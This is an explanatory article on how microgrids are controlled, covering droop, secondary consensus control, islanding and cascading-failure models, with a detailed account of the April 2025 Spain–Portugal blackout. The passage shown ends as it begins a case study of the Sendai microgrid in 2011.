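# Decentralised, AI-controlled infrastructure: how adaptive microgrids gain resilience and how they fail

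## How a microgrid works and how it is controlled

A microgrid is a local electricity network with a defined boundary that can run connected to the main grid or on its own. In the United States, most microgrids stay connected nearly all the time and separate when a storm, a fault or planned work interrupts the main supply. Others, in remote villages and on small islands, have no main grid to join. *Defining a Microgrid Using IEEE 2030.7* (Danley, 2019) quotes the US Department of Energy's definition that a microgrid "acts as a single controllable entity with respect to the grid". This means the utility should be able to treat all the devices inside the boundary as one customer or one small power station.

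Controllers must set the output of every battery and generator inside that boundary, often many times a second. Engineers have traditionally written the rules for this by hand. Researchers now also use learned controllers, which get their rules from machine learning, in many cases through trial and reward in a simulator (reinforcement learning). It is hard to judge what learned controllers add without knowing what physics and the older, simple feedback controls already do.

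People mostly build microgrids for resilience, the ability to keep essential service running during a severe disruption and to restore the rest quickly. Danley quotes a shorter definition from Sandia, a US national laboratory: remaining "operational in the face of adversity". Resilience differs from everyday reliability, which *Operational reliability*, from the US renewable-energy laboratory NREL, defines as the ability to balance supply and demand in real time and respond rapidly to unexpected events. A grid can be reliable for ten years and then leave a town dark for two weeks after a hurricane. A microgrid that cuts off most of its customers to keep a clinic powered through those two weeks would rate well on resilience despite its high count of interruptions.

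### Why supply has to match demand

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so generators have to produce power at the moment customers use it. The grid's frequency shows whether supply matches demand. Frequency is the number of cycles alternating current completes each second, normally 50 in Europe and 60 in North America. In a conventional grid, the generators all turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency. *Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020) explains that when a large power station fails, customers go on drawing the same power, and the remaining generators supply the difference from the energy of their own rotation. This slows them down, and the frequency falls. The stored energy, called the grid's inertia, covers the gap for a few seconds while the surviving power stations raise their output. If the frequency drops to 59.5 Hz in most of the United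 States, less than one percent below normal, relays start disconnecting customers to protect the rest of the system.

An islanded microgrid obeys the same physics with far less in reserve. The frequency f changes at the rate

df/dt = −f · ΔP / (2E)

where ΔP is the missing power and E is the energy in the rotating machines. Take a 50 Hz microgrid whose only engine stores 100 kilojoules in its rotor. When a 10 kW pump starts, the frequency begins to fall at 2.5 Hz per second, and at that rate it loses a full hertz in 0.4 seconds unless something responds. Some microgrids have no rotating machine at all. Their frequency is whatever the inverters' software produces, and it reflects the balance of supply and demand only because engineers programmed the inverters to make it do so.

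Frequency is the same across a network, but voltage varies from point to point with the supply and demand of real and reactive power nearby, according to *Reactive power services* by NESO, Britain's system operator. Reactive power is energy that moves back and forth between the sources and the electric and magnetic fields of lines, motors and transformers. It does no net work, but the current that carries it uses up capacity in wires and inverters. Motors and other equipment that store energy in a magnetic field absorb reactive power. Equipment that stores energy in an electric field, such as a capacitor or a long, lightly loaded cable, produces it. Too much reactive power in one place raises the voltage there, and a battery at the far end of the network can correct a frequency error while doing very little about that voltage.

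Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 because the grid voltage rose too high. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, lists gaps in voltage and reactive-power control among many interacting causes. According to the report, renewable plants in Spain held their reactive power at a fixed ratio to their output, so they did not react when the voltage rose. Generators that tripped also stopped absorbing reactive power, which left a surplus on the grid and raised the voltage further. Automatic load shedding started but could not stop the collapse. Load shedding is a remedy for low frequency, but it also reduces the current on the lines, and lightly loaded lines tend to run at a higher voltage.

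### The parts, and two kinds of inverter

A microgrid contains distributed energy resources, meaning small generators, batteries and controllable loads near where people use the electricity. Danley's list of generators includes solar panels, diesel and gas engines, microturbines and fuel cells. Storage usually means a battery, though a water heater can also store surplus midday solar power as heat. Load controls include thermostats, remote-disconnect meters and switches that disconnect a whole group of customers. Another switch connects the microgrid to the main grid, and a microgrid controller monitors all this equipment and sends it settings. Danley considers communication one of the largest design challenges because a utility's solar plant and a household thermostat use different links and protocols.

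Some breaker settings also have to change whenever the microgrid separates from the main grid. A short circuit on the main grid draws a very large current, and engineers set breakers to trip on it. The sources in an islanded microgrid can supply much less current, so a breaker with its usual setting may not open. Power may also flow through the breaker in the opposite direction.

Solar panels and batteries produce direct current, which an inverter converts to alternating current. A grid-following inverter measures the voltage at its terminals, estimates the angle of the voltage wave with a tracking circuit (a phase-locked loop) and injects current in step with it. *Research Roadmap on Grid-Forming Inverters* (Lin, Eto and colleagues, 2020) describes this type as acting like a current source, which works only while some other device maintains the voltage. A grid-forming inverter sets the magnitude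 and frequency of its own voltage wave, and the loads determine the current. Grid-following inverters alone cannot run an islanded microgrid, because they have no wave to follow, and they cannot restart a dead network either.

According to Lin and colleagues, nearly all grid-connected inverters in 2020 were grid-following. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (Dall'Anese, Simpson-Porco and colleagues, 2026) treats both grid-following and grid-forming control as commonplace. Danley rules out solar and wind as grid-forming sources because their output varies too much, and gives the job to an engine or a battery inverter, but Lin and colleagues include solar and wind among the candidates. In practice, headroom is probably what matters. The unit that forms the grid has to raise its output the instant somebody switches on a load, and a solar panel already producing all it can is unable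 to do that.

### Leaving the main grid and rejoining it

Danley follows IEEE 2030.7, the 2017 *Standard for the Specification of Microgrid Controllers*, which distinguishes two steady states, connected and islanded, and four transitions between them. The standard has been under revision since March 2025.

Separating from the main grid is easier when it is planned. The controller starts any spare generation and adjusts the load until local supply matches local demand, so that hardly any power crosses the boundary switch. Then it opens the switch, and one chosen unit changes from following the grid to forming it while the other sources keep following. Manufacturers set solar inverters to shut down when voltage or frequency strays, so that they do not energise a line that repair crews believe to be dead. An island's frequency strays more than the main grid's, so inverters with the usual settings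 might shut down when the island needs their power.

A microgrid has no time to prepare for an unplanned separation from the main grid. Suppose it was using 90 kW, 40 kW of it imported, when the main grid failed. The switch opens, and either local sources supply another 40 kW almost at once or the controller has to disconnect that much load. Danley notes that this is easy for a small dedicated microgrid such as a hospital's and harder for a whole distribution feeder with mixed customers, where the controller may have to disconnect everything except critical loads until more generation starts.

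Once separate, the island has to keep supply and demand in balance for as long as the outage lasts. It can do this indefinitely if it has a supply of fuel. If it relies on solar panels and a battery, the charge may not last until morning. On a bright day, when the battery is full and the panels produce more than the loads use, the controller has to turn the panels down or frequency and voltage will rise.

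Before the microgrid reconnects, the forming unit has to match the main grid's frequency and phase angle. Closing the switch out of phase can seriously damage generators and protective equipment. If the two frequencies differ by 0.1 Hz, the angle between the waves goes through a full circle every ten seconds, so the controller has to close the switch near when the waves line up. Immediately afterwards, the forming unit goes back to following the main grid.

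How often the controllers run can determine whether connected microgrids stay stable. *Autonomous and Distributed Synchronization and Restoration of an Islanded Network of Microgrids* (2025) simulated several islanded microgrids connecting to form a network. The network stayed stable when primary and secondary control ran every 11.1 milliseconds, but at 22.2 milliseconds it became unstable after the breakers closed. This result comes from one simulated network, and the paper suggests that more robust control schemes could handle longer intervals.

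The remaining transition is a black start, which restarts an island that has collapsed or run out of stored energy. The controller keeps the boundary switch open, disconnects all but the most critical loads, starts a source that can form the grid, recharges the battery at least partly, and only then reconnects the other loads in order of priority.

### Droop: sharing a load without messages

When several inverters form an island together, they have to share the load. Droop control does this without communication by having each source lower its frequency in proportion to the power it delivers. Dall'Anese and colleagues trace the idea to the fly-ball governor, which Christiaan Huygens invented in the seventeenth century and James Watt adapted to steam engines in the eighteenth. Mukul Chandorkar, Deepak Divan and Rambabu Adapa applied it to inverters in the early 1990s.

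Consider two inverters, one able to deliver 100 kW and the other 50 kW. Each runs at 50.5 Hz with no load and falls in a straight line to 49.5 Hz at full load:

f = 50.5 − m · P

The slope m is 1 Hz over 100 kW, or 0.01 Hz per kW, for the large inverter and 0.02 Hz per kW for the small one. When the two supply a 90 kW load, they must run at the same frequency in the steady state, so 0.01 · P₁ = 0.02 · P₂, and the large inverter carries twice as much as the small one. The large inverter delivers 60 kW and the small one 30 kW, at 50.5 − 0.6 = 49.9 Hz.

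The physics pushes them to that point. Suppose each inverter starts with 45 kW. The small one then runs at 49.6 Hz and the large one at 50.05 Hz, so the large inverter's voltage wave moves ahead. Power flows more strongly from the source whose wave is ahead, and the large inverter takes on load until the two frequencies meet. For any number of inverters with the same no-load frequency f₀, the result is

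f = f₀ − P_load / Σ(1/mᵢ)

which here gives 50.5 − 90/(100 + 50) = 49.9 Hz again. *Synchronization and Power Sharing for Droop-Controlled Inverters in Islanded Microgrids* (2012) contains a proof that proportional droop settings give proportional sharing, even when the inverters do not run at identical voltages.

The same arithmetic applies to some failures. If the small inverter trips, the large one picks up all 90 kW and the frequency settles at 49.6 Hz, without any communication. If the large one trips, the 50 kW inverter is left with a 90 kW load. Droop control cannot make up the shortfall, so the island must shed load or it will lose power.

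Voltage has a droop rule of the same form, in which each inverter lowers its voltage as it delivers more reactive power. This rule works less well because frequency is the same across the whole island, while the voltage each inverter measures depends on the line between it and the load. *Secondary Frequency and Voltage Control of Islanded Microgrids via Distributed Averaging* (Simpson-Porco, Shafiee and colleagues, 2015) shows that two identical inverters on lines of unequal reactance deliver unequal amounts of reactive power.

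### The three control layers

Droop leaves the example island at 49.9 Hz, and a heavier load would take it lower. Engineers call droop and other fast stabilising rules primary control, and add two slower layers. Secondary control returns frequency and voltage to their targets. Tertiary control handles exchanges with the main grid or neighbouring microgrids, and usually also economic choices such as when to charge the battery, buy power or run the diesel engine.

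Sources differ somewhat on how fast each layer is. Simpson-Porco, Espina and colleagues (2022), in *Controls & Communications Modeling*, give typical time constants for microgrids, while *Bio-inspired Microgrid Management based on Brain's Sensorimotor Gating* (2025) gives wider ranges. The table compares both with Dall'Anese and colleagues' figures for the main grid.

| Layer | Microgrid, time constant (Simpson-Porco and colleagues, 2022) | Microgrid, range (*Bio-inspired Microgrid Management based on Brain's Sensorimotor Gating*) | Main grid (Dall'Anese and colleagues) |
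|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | about 1 second | milliseconds to seconds | seconds |
| Secondary | 5 to 10 seconds | seconds to minutes | tens of seconds to minutes |
| Tertiary | minutes to hours | minutes to hours | slower still |

The differences in speed between the control layers make the design easier, because an engineer working on a slow layer can assume that the faster one has already settled. Reducing these differences can be safe, but engineers have to check that it is. Simpson-Porco and colleagues (2022) attributed no effect on stability to tertiary control, but warned that secondary control may have one.

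### How secondary controllers agree

To bring the two-inverter island back to 50 Hz, secondary control can raise both droop lines by 0.1 Hz, so that each starts from 50.6 Hz. The large inverter still delivers 60 kW and the small one 30 kW. If only the large inverter makes the correction, the small one stays on its old line and delivers 25 kW at 50 Hz, so the large one has to supply 65 kW. The frequency is correct, but the load is no longer split 2:1. Infinitely many pairs of shifts would give 50 Hz, and controllers that each correct the frequency independently may settle on any of them. The inverters have to exchange data to make sure they apply the same shift.

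A simple averaging rule is enough. Let xᵢ be the value that controller i holds. Each controller keeps moving its value towards those of its neighbours:

dxᵢ/dt = −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)

In the consensus rule, the weight aᵢⱼ is positive if controller i receives data from controller j and zero otherwise. For example, three controllers in a row might hold 0, 0.06 and 0.24, with only the middle one communicating with both others. If each controller moves a quarter of the way towards each neighbour's value, the values after one step are 0.015, 0.09 and 0.195. Their sum is still 0.30, and further steps bring all three to the average, 0.10. The two end controllers never communicate directly, because the rule needs only a path of links between any two controllers. However, the rule does not check whether a neighbour's number is true, which an attacker can exploit.

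Simpson-Porco and colleagues in 2015 combined this rule with a correction for frequency. Each inverter adds a shift Ωᵢ to its droop line and updates it by

k · dΩᵢ/dt = −(fᵢ − f*) − Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (Ωᵢ − Ωⱼ)

where f* is the target frequency and k sets the speed. (Their version uses angular frequency, which changes only the units.) When everything has settled the left side is zero for every inverter. Add the equations together and, with equal weights in both directions, the averaging terms cancel in pairs, so the common frequency must equal the target. What remains can be zero everywhere only if all the shifts are equal, and equal shifts preserve the sharing.

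They tested the method on four inverters at Aalborg University in Denmark, two rated at 1,400 watts and two at 700. For the first seven seconds only droop control ran, and the frequency stayed off target. Once the secondary controllers started, the error quickly disappeared, and the frequency held with only small transients when the team disconnected and reconnected a load. In another run the team cut the communication link between two of the inverters, and the method worked just as well. The four inverters communicated in a ring, so one cut still left a path between any two of them, though a second cut could have split the ring.

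Secondary control of voltage involves a trade-off between holding the nominal voltage and sharing reactive power equally. Holding every inverter at exactly the nominal voltage makes the reactive power even more unequal than under droop alone, while forcing equal sharing can move the voltages well away from nominal. Simpson-Porco and colleagues built a controller that makes this trade-off adjustable, and got good results when one inverter held the nominal voltage and the others shared reactive power. They also showed that badly chosen settings in the voltage controller can destabilise the droop layer beneath it, which their frequency controller never does.

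### Central, distributed and local control, and what "decentralised" can mean

A central controller could have done the same job by collecting every measurement, computing one correction and broadcasting it. Simpson-Porco and colleagues (2022) describe the tradeoff between central and distributed control. Central control is simple and makes complicated functions such as energy management possible, but it is a single point of failure and scales badly. In distributed control, neighbouring controllers exchange data and each computes its own action. This tolerates failures and is easy to expand, but makes complicated functions difficult to build. Fully local control, such as droop, uses only what a device measures at its own terminals. Real microgrids combine these approaches. Primary control is normally local, tertiary control is normally central, and secondary control can be central or distributed.

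The word "decentralised" can mislead because it has several meanings. *Multiobjective optimization-based design and dispatch of islanded, hybrid microgrids* (2026) follows the usual engineering division into centralised, decentralised and distributed architectures, where "decentralised" means that each device acts on its own data. In wider use, people call an energy system decentralised for at least four largely unrelated reasons. Ownership is decentralised when many people or firms own the equipment. Generation is decentralised when the power comes from many places. Computation is decentralised when the calculations run on many devices. Authority is decentralised when no single party can issue commands or change settings across all the devices.

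Suppose ten thousand homes each have a battery and an inverter that calculates its own droop response. Ownership, generation and computation are all spread out, but authority is centralised if the manufacturer can rewrite every droop setting with one software update. The batteries then form a single fleet, meaning many devices that one party can command or update remotely. A hundred hospital campuses could be the reverse. Each may have one owner and one controller that runs everything on the site, but if no outside party can reach more than one of those controllers, a bad command at one hospital affects only that hospital.

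## How local generation and islanding limit cascading failures

Most large blackouts start with a small fault, such as the failure of a line or power station. Its load shifts at once to other equipment, because current flows through every available path. If the shift overloads one of those paths, a relay disconnects it to prevent damage, and the load shifts again. This process, called a cascading failure, continues until the remaining equipment can carry the load or until frequency or voltage collapses. Every relay involved may work as designed, since each protects a single line or generator regardless of the effect on the rest of the grid.

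### Three lines into a city

Suppose three identical parallel lines, each able to carry 80 MW, bring 180 MW to a city, with 60 MW on each. If a falling tree knocks out one line, the other two have to carry 90 MW each, so their relays disconnect them too and the city loses power.

With 40 MW of generation inside the city, the lines have to bring in only 140 MW, or about 47 MW each. When one trips, the other two rise to 70 MW each and stay in service. Even 20 MW of local generation would be just enough, because two lines can carry 160 MW. But the local sources have to keep running through the disturbance. If they disconnect when the voltage dips, the two remaining lines have to carry 90 MW each, and the cascade proceeds as before.

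A similar failure occurred in the Czech Republic. According to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), a broken wire tripped a 400 kV line, and generation in one part of the system then fell unexpectedly. Within a couple of minutes, the lost generation led to growing overloads elsewhere in the transmission grid.

Islanding can also reduce the load on the lines. Suppose the city has no generation running, but microgrids with a combined load of 30 MW can switch to their own batteries and engines. If they separate as soon as the line trips, the two remaining lines carry 75 MW each and stay in service. If they separate too late, the rest of the city loses power, but the microgrids still supply their own customers.

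Islanding has the opposite effect when the microgrid exports power. Suppose all 40 MW of the city's generation is inside one microgrid whose own load is 10 MW. If it islands when the line trips, the rest of the city loses 30 MW of supply. The flow on each of the two remaining lines rises from 70 to 85 MW and both trip, which blacks out the rest of the city while the microgrid keeps its power.

An island that forms by accident is unlikely to survive. Suppose the last two lines into a city open, leaving 40 MW of generation to supply 180 MW of load, a shortfall of 140 MW. With 160 megajoules stored in the city's rotating machines, the frequency starts to fall at about 22 Hz per second, too fast for load shedding to keep up. Engineers therefore draw a microgrid's boundary in advance so that the sources inside can supply at least the critical loads.

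These figures are for settled flows, but the flows can go higher before they settle. With 40 MW of local generation, each remaining line still carries about 47 MW just after the third one opens, because the rotating machines at either end have not yet moved relative to each other. The city is short of power, so its machines slow down and the flow rises. With almost no damping, it would swing past the settled value of 70 MW to nearly 93 MW. *Dynamically induced cascading failures in power grids* (2017), by Benjamin Schäfer and colleagues, simulated such swings together with lines that trip when their flow passes a limit, and found that swings lasting only seconds could start cascades that a calculation of the settled flows would miss. A line takes minutes to overheat, so a brief swing does little harm by itself. How far this result applies to a real grid depends on how quickly its relays act.

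### How much connection is best

A neighbouring network can help in an emergency but can also pass on its own failures. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) used a sandpile model to look for the best amount of connection between networks. Grains of sand, which represent load, fall on nodes at random. A node with three links topples when it holds three grains, passing one to each neighbour, and the neighbours may then topple too. A small share of the moving grains disappears, which keeps the network from filling up.

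One simulation connected two networks of 2,000 nodes each. Every node had three links inside its own network and, with probability p, one link to the other network. The simulation added two million grains, or units of load. As p rose from almost zero to about 0.075 (roughly 150 links between the networks), the chance of a cascade toppling more than half of one network fell by about 70 percent. At higher values of p, that risk rose again. A few links allow the neighbouring network to absorb excess load, but when there are many, load can return and the neighbour's own cascades can spread in.

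The best value of p depended on which size of cascade the owner wanted to avoid. Complete isolation gave the fewest small cascades but more of the largest ones. When one network had four internal links per node and the other had three, the stronger network did best at a p of about 0.3 and the weaker one at about 0.05, so their owners would not agree on how many links to build between them.

Adding links also made the largest cascades across the two networks combined somewhat bigger. This result depends on the model's assumption that a node's capacity equals its number of links, which means every new link adds sand to the system. When Brummitt and colleagues moved existing links instead of adding new ones, the largest overall cascades did not grow significantly. They argue that the assumption is realistic because new lines between grids often come with new demand.

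Brummitt and colleagues also studied two real grids in the southeastern United States, with 439 and 504 nodes and only eight lines between them. That is about 0.02 links per node, within the range where adding connections still reduced large cascades in each grid. As they acknowledge, the model's sand does not obey the laws that govern electric current. It also does not flow from generators to customers, so 0.075 should not be used as a planning target.

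More importantly for microgrids, the model leaves out the possibility of opening a link. A microgrid can stay connected while its neighbours are useful and disconnect when they have problems. In principle, this gives it most of the benefit of connection with less of the risk, provided the switch opens in time and disconnecting does not make things worse for the rest of the network.

### Many small generators and one frequency

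Sandpile models have no frequency, so they cannot show whether many small generators will stay in step. Rohden, Sorge and colleagues (2012), in *Self-Organized Synchronization in Decentralized Power Grids*, treated every generator and consumer as a rotating machine. In a common form of this model, machine i obeys

Iᵢ · d²θᵢ/dt² = Pᵢ − Dᵢ · dθᵢ/dt + Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

where θ is the machine's angle relative to the grid's normal rotation, I its inertia, D its damping, and P the power it produces (positive) or consumes (negative). K is the capacity of the line between two machines. If one generator sends power P to one consumer, a steady flow exists only when K is at least P. Even then, with weak damping, the pair can also end up in a lasting outage, in which the machines slip past each other and no steady power flows. Whether the pair recovers from a disturbance depends on how hard the disturbance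 pushed it.

Rohden and colleagues applied the model to the layout of the British transmission grid, with 120 nodes and 165 lines. They began with ten large power stations and replaced them one by one, each with ten small generators at random places. The grid then needed less line capacity to synchronise, and it had fewer critical lines, where losing just one would bring the grid down. Part of the reason is that the lines next to a large station carry a heavy load. But synchronisation still became easier when those lines had ten times the capacity of the rest, so the benefit did not depend on relieving them.

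However, the more decentralised the grid, the smaller the short surge in demand it could survive. The team tested this by raising every consumer's demand for five seconds and then returning it to normal. All the grids coped with surges a few times larger than the normal load.

*Impact of network topology on synchrony of oscillatory power grids* (Rohden, Sorge and colleagues, 2013) includes a simple calculation that helps to explain why small sources can use weaker lines. If a power station supplies twelve consumers through four lines, each line must carry the load of three consumers, whereas a small source with a separate line to each of three consumers needs each line to carry the load of only one. Decentralisation also made synchronisation easier in the paper's regular, random and small-world networks (mostly local networks with a few long links).

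More recent work qualifies this conclusion. Kim and Arenas (2026), in *Decentralization can hinder frequency synchronization in power grids through multiple phase transitions*, point out that earlier studies usually kept inertia and damping fixed as generators became smaller. They made both proportional to the power produced and consumed at each node, and simulated 1,024 nodes with three links each. As more nodes got generators, the line strength needed for synchronisation first fell and then rose. When about 60 to 80 percent of nodes had generators, the network synchronised in two steps, with some consumers joining late.

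The rise in required line strength appeared only when Kim and Arenas started with weak links and strengthened them. It disappeared when they started from a synchronised network and weakened the links, and also when they increased the damping. The problem may therefore matter more for a grid reconnecting after a blackout than for one already running. With data from British solar panels and London households, the required line strength levelled off over a wide range instead of rising. Decentralisation can help synchronisation, but based on this model, further decentralisation may not always help.

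### When a new line makes things worse

Extra lines usually strengthen a grid, but some weaken it. Suppose 120 MW flows from a power station to a town along a northern and a southern route. Each route has a short line and a long line with three times the reactance, which limits how much power flows for a given difference in voltage angle between the line's ends. The short line comes first on the northern route and last on the southern route. Both routes have the same total reactance, so each carries 60 MW.

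Now engineers build a very short line between the midpoints. Most of the power leaves the station on the northern short line, crosses the new line, and reaches the town on the southern short line. These two short lines now carry 90 MW each, and the long lines carry 30 MW each. If every line has a limit of 80 MW, the new connection has overloaded two lines in a grid that previously had no overloads.

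Adding a link to a power grid can destabilise it, a form of Braess's paradox, which Dietrich Braess first described for roads. Witthaut and Timme (2012), in *Braess's paradox in oscillator networks, desynchronization and power outage*, found that some added links destroyed synchronism in the same rotating-machine model that Rohden and colleagues used. *Nonlocal failures in complex supply networks by single link additions* (2013) adds that generators in a real grid would shut down automatically once they lost synchronism, which could cause a major outage.

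Only some possible new lines have this effect, and planners can look for them in advance. *Predicting the occurrence of Braess paradox in the synchronization threshold* (2026) presents a method for predicting whether a new link will make synchronisation harder, without recalculating the whole network for every candidate. Planners who join neighbouring microgrids need to check whether the new cable can carry its own load and whether adding it would overload a line elsewhere.

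### When power and communications need each other

Grids also depend on communication networks, which themselves need electricity. Buldyrev and colleagues modelled this mutual dependence in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009). In their basic model, each node in a power network depends on one node in a communication network, and vice versa. When some power stations fail at random, the servers that depend on them stop, which cuts other servers off from the main part of their network. Power stations that relied on those servers then shut down, and failures keep spreading between the two networks until no more nodes fail.

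In such models, a single network breaks up gradually as more nodes fail, but two interdependent networks can collapse abruptly, according to *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of the field. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that wide variation in the number of links per node, which helps a single network survive random failures, makes interdependent networks more fragile.

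The model's strict one-to-one dependence exaggerates the danger for a well-designed microgrid. Servers have backup batteries, and an inverter under droop control can keep sharing load after all communication stops. Secondary control would stop correcting the frequency, but the microgrid would keep supplying power. The model better describes a badly designed microgrid, such as one whose inverters shut down when they lose contact with a central server.

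### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The sandpile model omits voltage, and the rotating-machine models above treat it as fixed. But the blackout in Spain and Portugal was a voltage failure that happened while many transmission lines were carrying little power. The timeline below combines briefing slides from ENTSO-E with Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the expert panel's 472-page final report.

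| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Oscillation at 0.63 Hz, mainly in Spain and Portugal |
| 12:19–12:22 | Slower oscillation at about 0.2 Hz between large areas of the European grid |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on high voltage, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation near Badajoz disconnects |
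| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, disconnects |

Cambridge University's energy policy research group (EPRG, 2026) attributes the faster oscillation to malfunctioning controls at an unnamed solar plant. Operators calmed the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting internal lines. Both measures reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage dipped during the oscillations. At 12:32 only about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in service, and staff had to switch in the rest by hand.

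Then large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. Because they kept a fixed ratio of reactive to active power, they also absorbed less reactive power, which raised the voltage. According to Power Magazine, another 208 MW of smaller wind and solar plants reduced their output or disconnected for unknown reasons. The local grids' net demand also rose by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop panels switched off in response to high voltage. Each large plant that tripped then raised the voltage closer to the level at which the next would trip.

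Spain left very little margin between the highest voltage it allowed on the grid and the voltage at which generators could disconnect. Its 400 kV grid was allowed to reach 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in most of Europe, but generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some plants had even lower trip settings, and some tripped without any delay. According to a section of the final report reposted on the Gruizlegal blog (2026), the voltage was more than 10 percent above nominal for 16 seconds.

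Accounts of the blackout differ in emphasis. A technical review by EPRI, a US electricity research institute, describes a systemic problem with voltage control and notes that high voltage had often disconnected generators and customers before. The Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa sponsored that review. The expert panel also faulted several conventional power stations for not supplying the reactive power expected of them. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) adds that Spain's grid operator had already asked for renewable plants to help control voltage and was waiting for the regulator's approval.

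### Which local controls could have helped

The strongest candidate is a rule that makes each plant absorb more reactive power as its own voltage rises:

Q = k · (V − V*)

where Q is the reactive power absorbed, V the measured voltage, V* the target and k the strength of the response. With a target of 400 kV and a k of 2 megavars per kilovolt, a plant absorbs 40 megavars at 420 kV and 70 at 435 kV. Compare a 100 MW plant with a fixed ratio that absorbs 20 megavars at full output. When it cuts its output by half, it absorbs only 10, however high the voltage has gone.

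This rule needs no communication, and UKERC says the renewable plants were capable of such control but nobody required it of them. According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations show that larger reactive-power margins could have prevented the cascade. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) offers similar evidence from benchmark networks, where its method found fast reactive-power actions that prevented further trips whenever it classified such actions as feasible. This evidence is weaker than a reconstruction of the Spanish grid would be. The rule is also limited because an inverter already running at full current has little capacity left to absorb reactive power.

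Automatic switching of the shunt reactors would probably have helped too, since much of their capacity was unused. Trip settings that matched the rules and allowed for short voltage spikes would probably also have helped. Delaying the trips by a second or two might not have been enough by itself, because the voltage stayed high for much longer, but plants that stay connected and absorb reactive power can help lower it.

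Local controls that respond to frequency would have done much less, because frequency fell only after the voltage cascade was well under way. In the panel's simulations, Spain and Portugal still lost synchronism even with much more inertia, so inverters programmed only to imitate inertia would not have solved the problem. Load shedding could not stop the cascade either. Cutting off a whole neighbourhood also cuts off its solar generation, so the panel recommends schemes that avoid disconnecting areas that send power to the grid.

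Microgrids could have kept their own customers supplied in Spain, but islanding would probably not have stopped the cascade. When a microgrid that imports power disconnects from the grid, it relieves an overloaded line. If the lines are lightly loaded and the voltage is already too high, disconnecting may push the voltage higher. UKERC notes that local solar power also makes high voltage more likely on sunny days, because it reduces the flow on transmission lines. Local generation helps the three-line city by reducing the load on its lines, but in Spain lightly loaded lines were part of the problem, and local sources needed to control voltage as well as supply power.

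### What separation costs

The most obvious disadvantage of separating is that a microgrid can no longer draw power from its neighbours. Suppose two microgrids each have a 50 kW load and a 100 kW generator that fails to start 5 percent of the time. If they are separate, each has a 5 percent chance of losing power. If they are linked, either generator can supply both loads, so they lose power only if both generators fail, which happens 0.25 percent of the time if the failures are independent. A shared fuel supplier or a fault on the connecting line would reduce this advantage.

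Small networks also have less variety in supply and demand. Suppose each of 100 houses uses 1 kW on average, with a standard deviation of 1 kW, and the houses vary independently. One house needs 3 kW of capacity to cover its average plus two standard deviations. By the same standard, the 100 houses together need 120 kW, or 1.2 kW each, because their peaks rarely coincide. Weather weakens this effect, since a cold evening raises demand across a town and one bank of cloud can cover all its solar panels. A wider grid can bring power from places with different weather.

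Splitting a large grid can also cause a blackout. The exporting part suddenly has too much power and the importing part too little, and each has only its own inertia to slow the change in frequency. For example, if a part loses 5 GW of imports and has 100 gigajoules of stored kinetic energy, its frequency initially falls at 1.25 Hz per second. ENTSO-E's *Project Inertia Phase II* (2023) calculated how quickly frequency would change in many possible splits of the European grid in 2030 and 2040, and examined whether a total blackout could follow even when the initial change was slower than 1 Hz per second.

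Adding connections between grids does not always help. Damian Cortinas, the chair of ENTSO-E's board, told Reuters that doubling Spain's links with its neighbours would not have prevented the blackout or sped up the recovery (The Sun Malaysia, *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*). But *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025), from the EU's energy regulator, ACER, credits the restoration to hydropower and other local generation together with the existing connections to France and Morocco.

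The collapse took less than 90 seconds, but reconnecting was slow. Portugal's grid was fully back at 00:22 the next morning and Spain's at about 04:00, more than fifteen hours after the collapse. Operators tried to black-start small islands and then join them. According to Power Magazine, several attempts failed, including ones in Galicia, Toledo and Andalusia, and those regions had to wait for power from neighbouring areas. Some power stations had trouble starting, and uncontrollable solar and wind generation made the islands hard to stabilise. Voice communication also failed at local grid companies and generators. The panel now recommends realistic tests of black starts and island operation every three years, and clear rules for when solar panels may reconnect.

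## What microgrids have done in real outages

A microgrid helps its customers in a blackout only if it manages to island, and then only as far as its own sources can carry the load. Those two factors give a simple measure of benefit. Let L be the load, T the length of the outage, p the chance that islanding succeeds and c the share of the load that the island then covers. The expected unserved energy is

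E = L · T · (1 − p · c)

A 200 kW load needs 9,600 kWh over a 48-hour outage. If a microgrid islands successfully 90 percent of the time and then supplies 80 percent of the load, the expected unserved energy is 9,600 × (1 − 0.72) = 2,688 kWh. Failed islanding accounts for 960 kWh of that and limited supply for the other 1,728 kWh, so in this example, adding enough generation to supply the full load would help more than making islanding perfectly reliable.

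Outcomes vary widely around the average. In nine outages out of ten the site goes without 1,920 kWh, and in the tenth it loses all power. The formula also gives a kilowatt-hour for a ventilator the same weight as one for a vending machine, so a field case is only informative if we know which loads stayed on.

### Sendai, 2011

The microgrid at Tohoku Fukushi University in Sendai, Japan, had two 350 kW gas engines, 50 kW of solar panels, a fuel cell and a lead-acid battery that protected the most sensitive loads. *The Sendai Microgrid Operational Experience in the Aftermath of the Tohoku Earthquake* (Hirose, Shimakage and colleagues) gives a timeline of what happened after the magnitude 9.0 earthquake of 11 March 2011.

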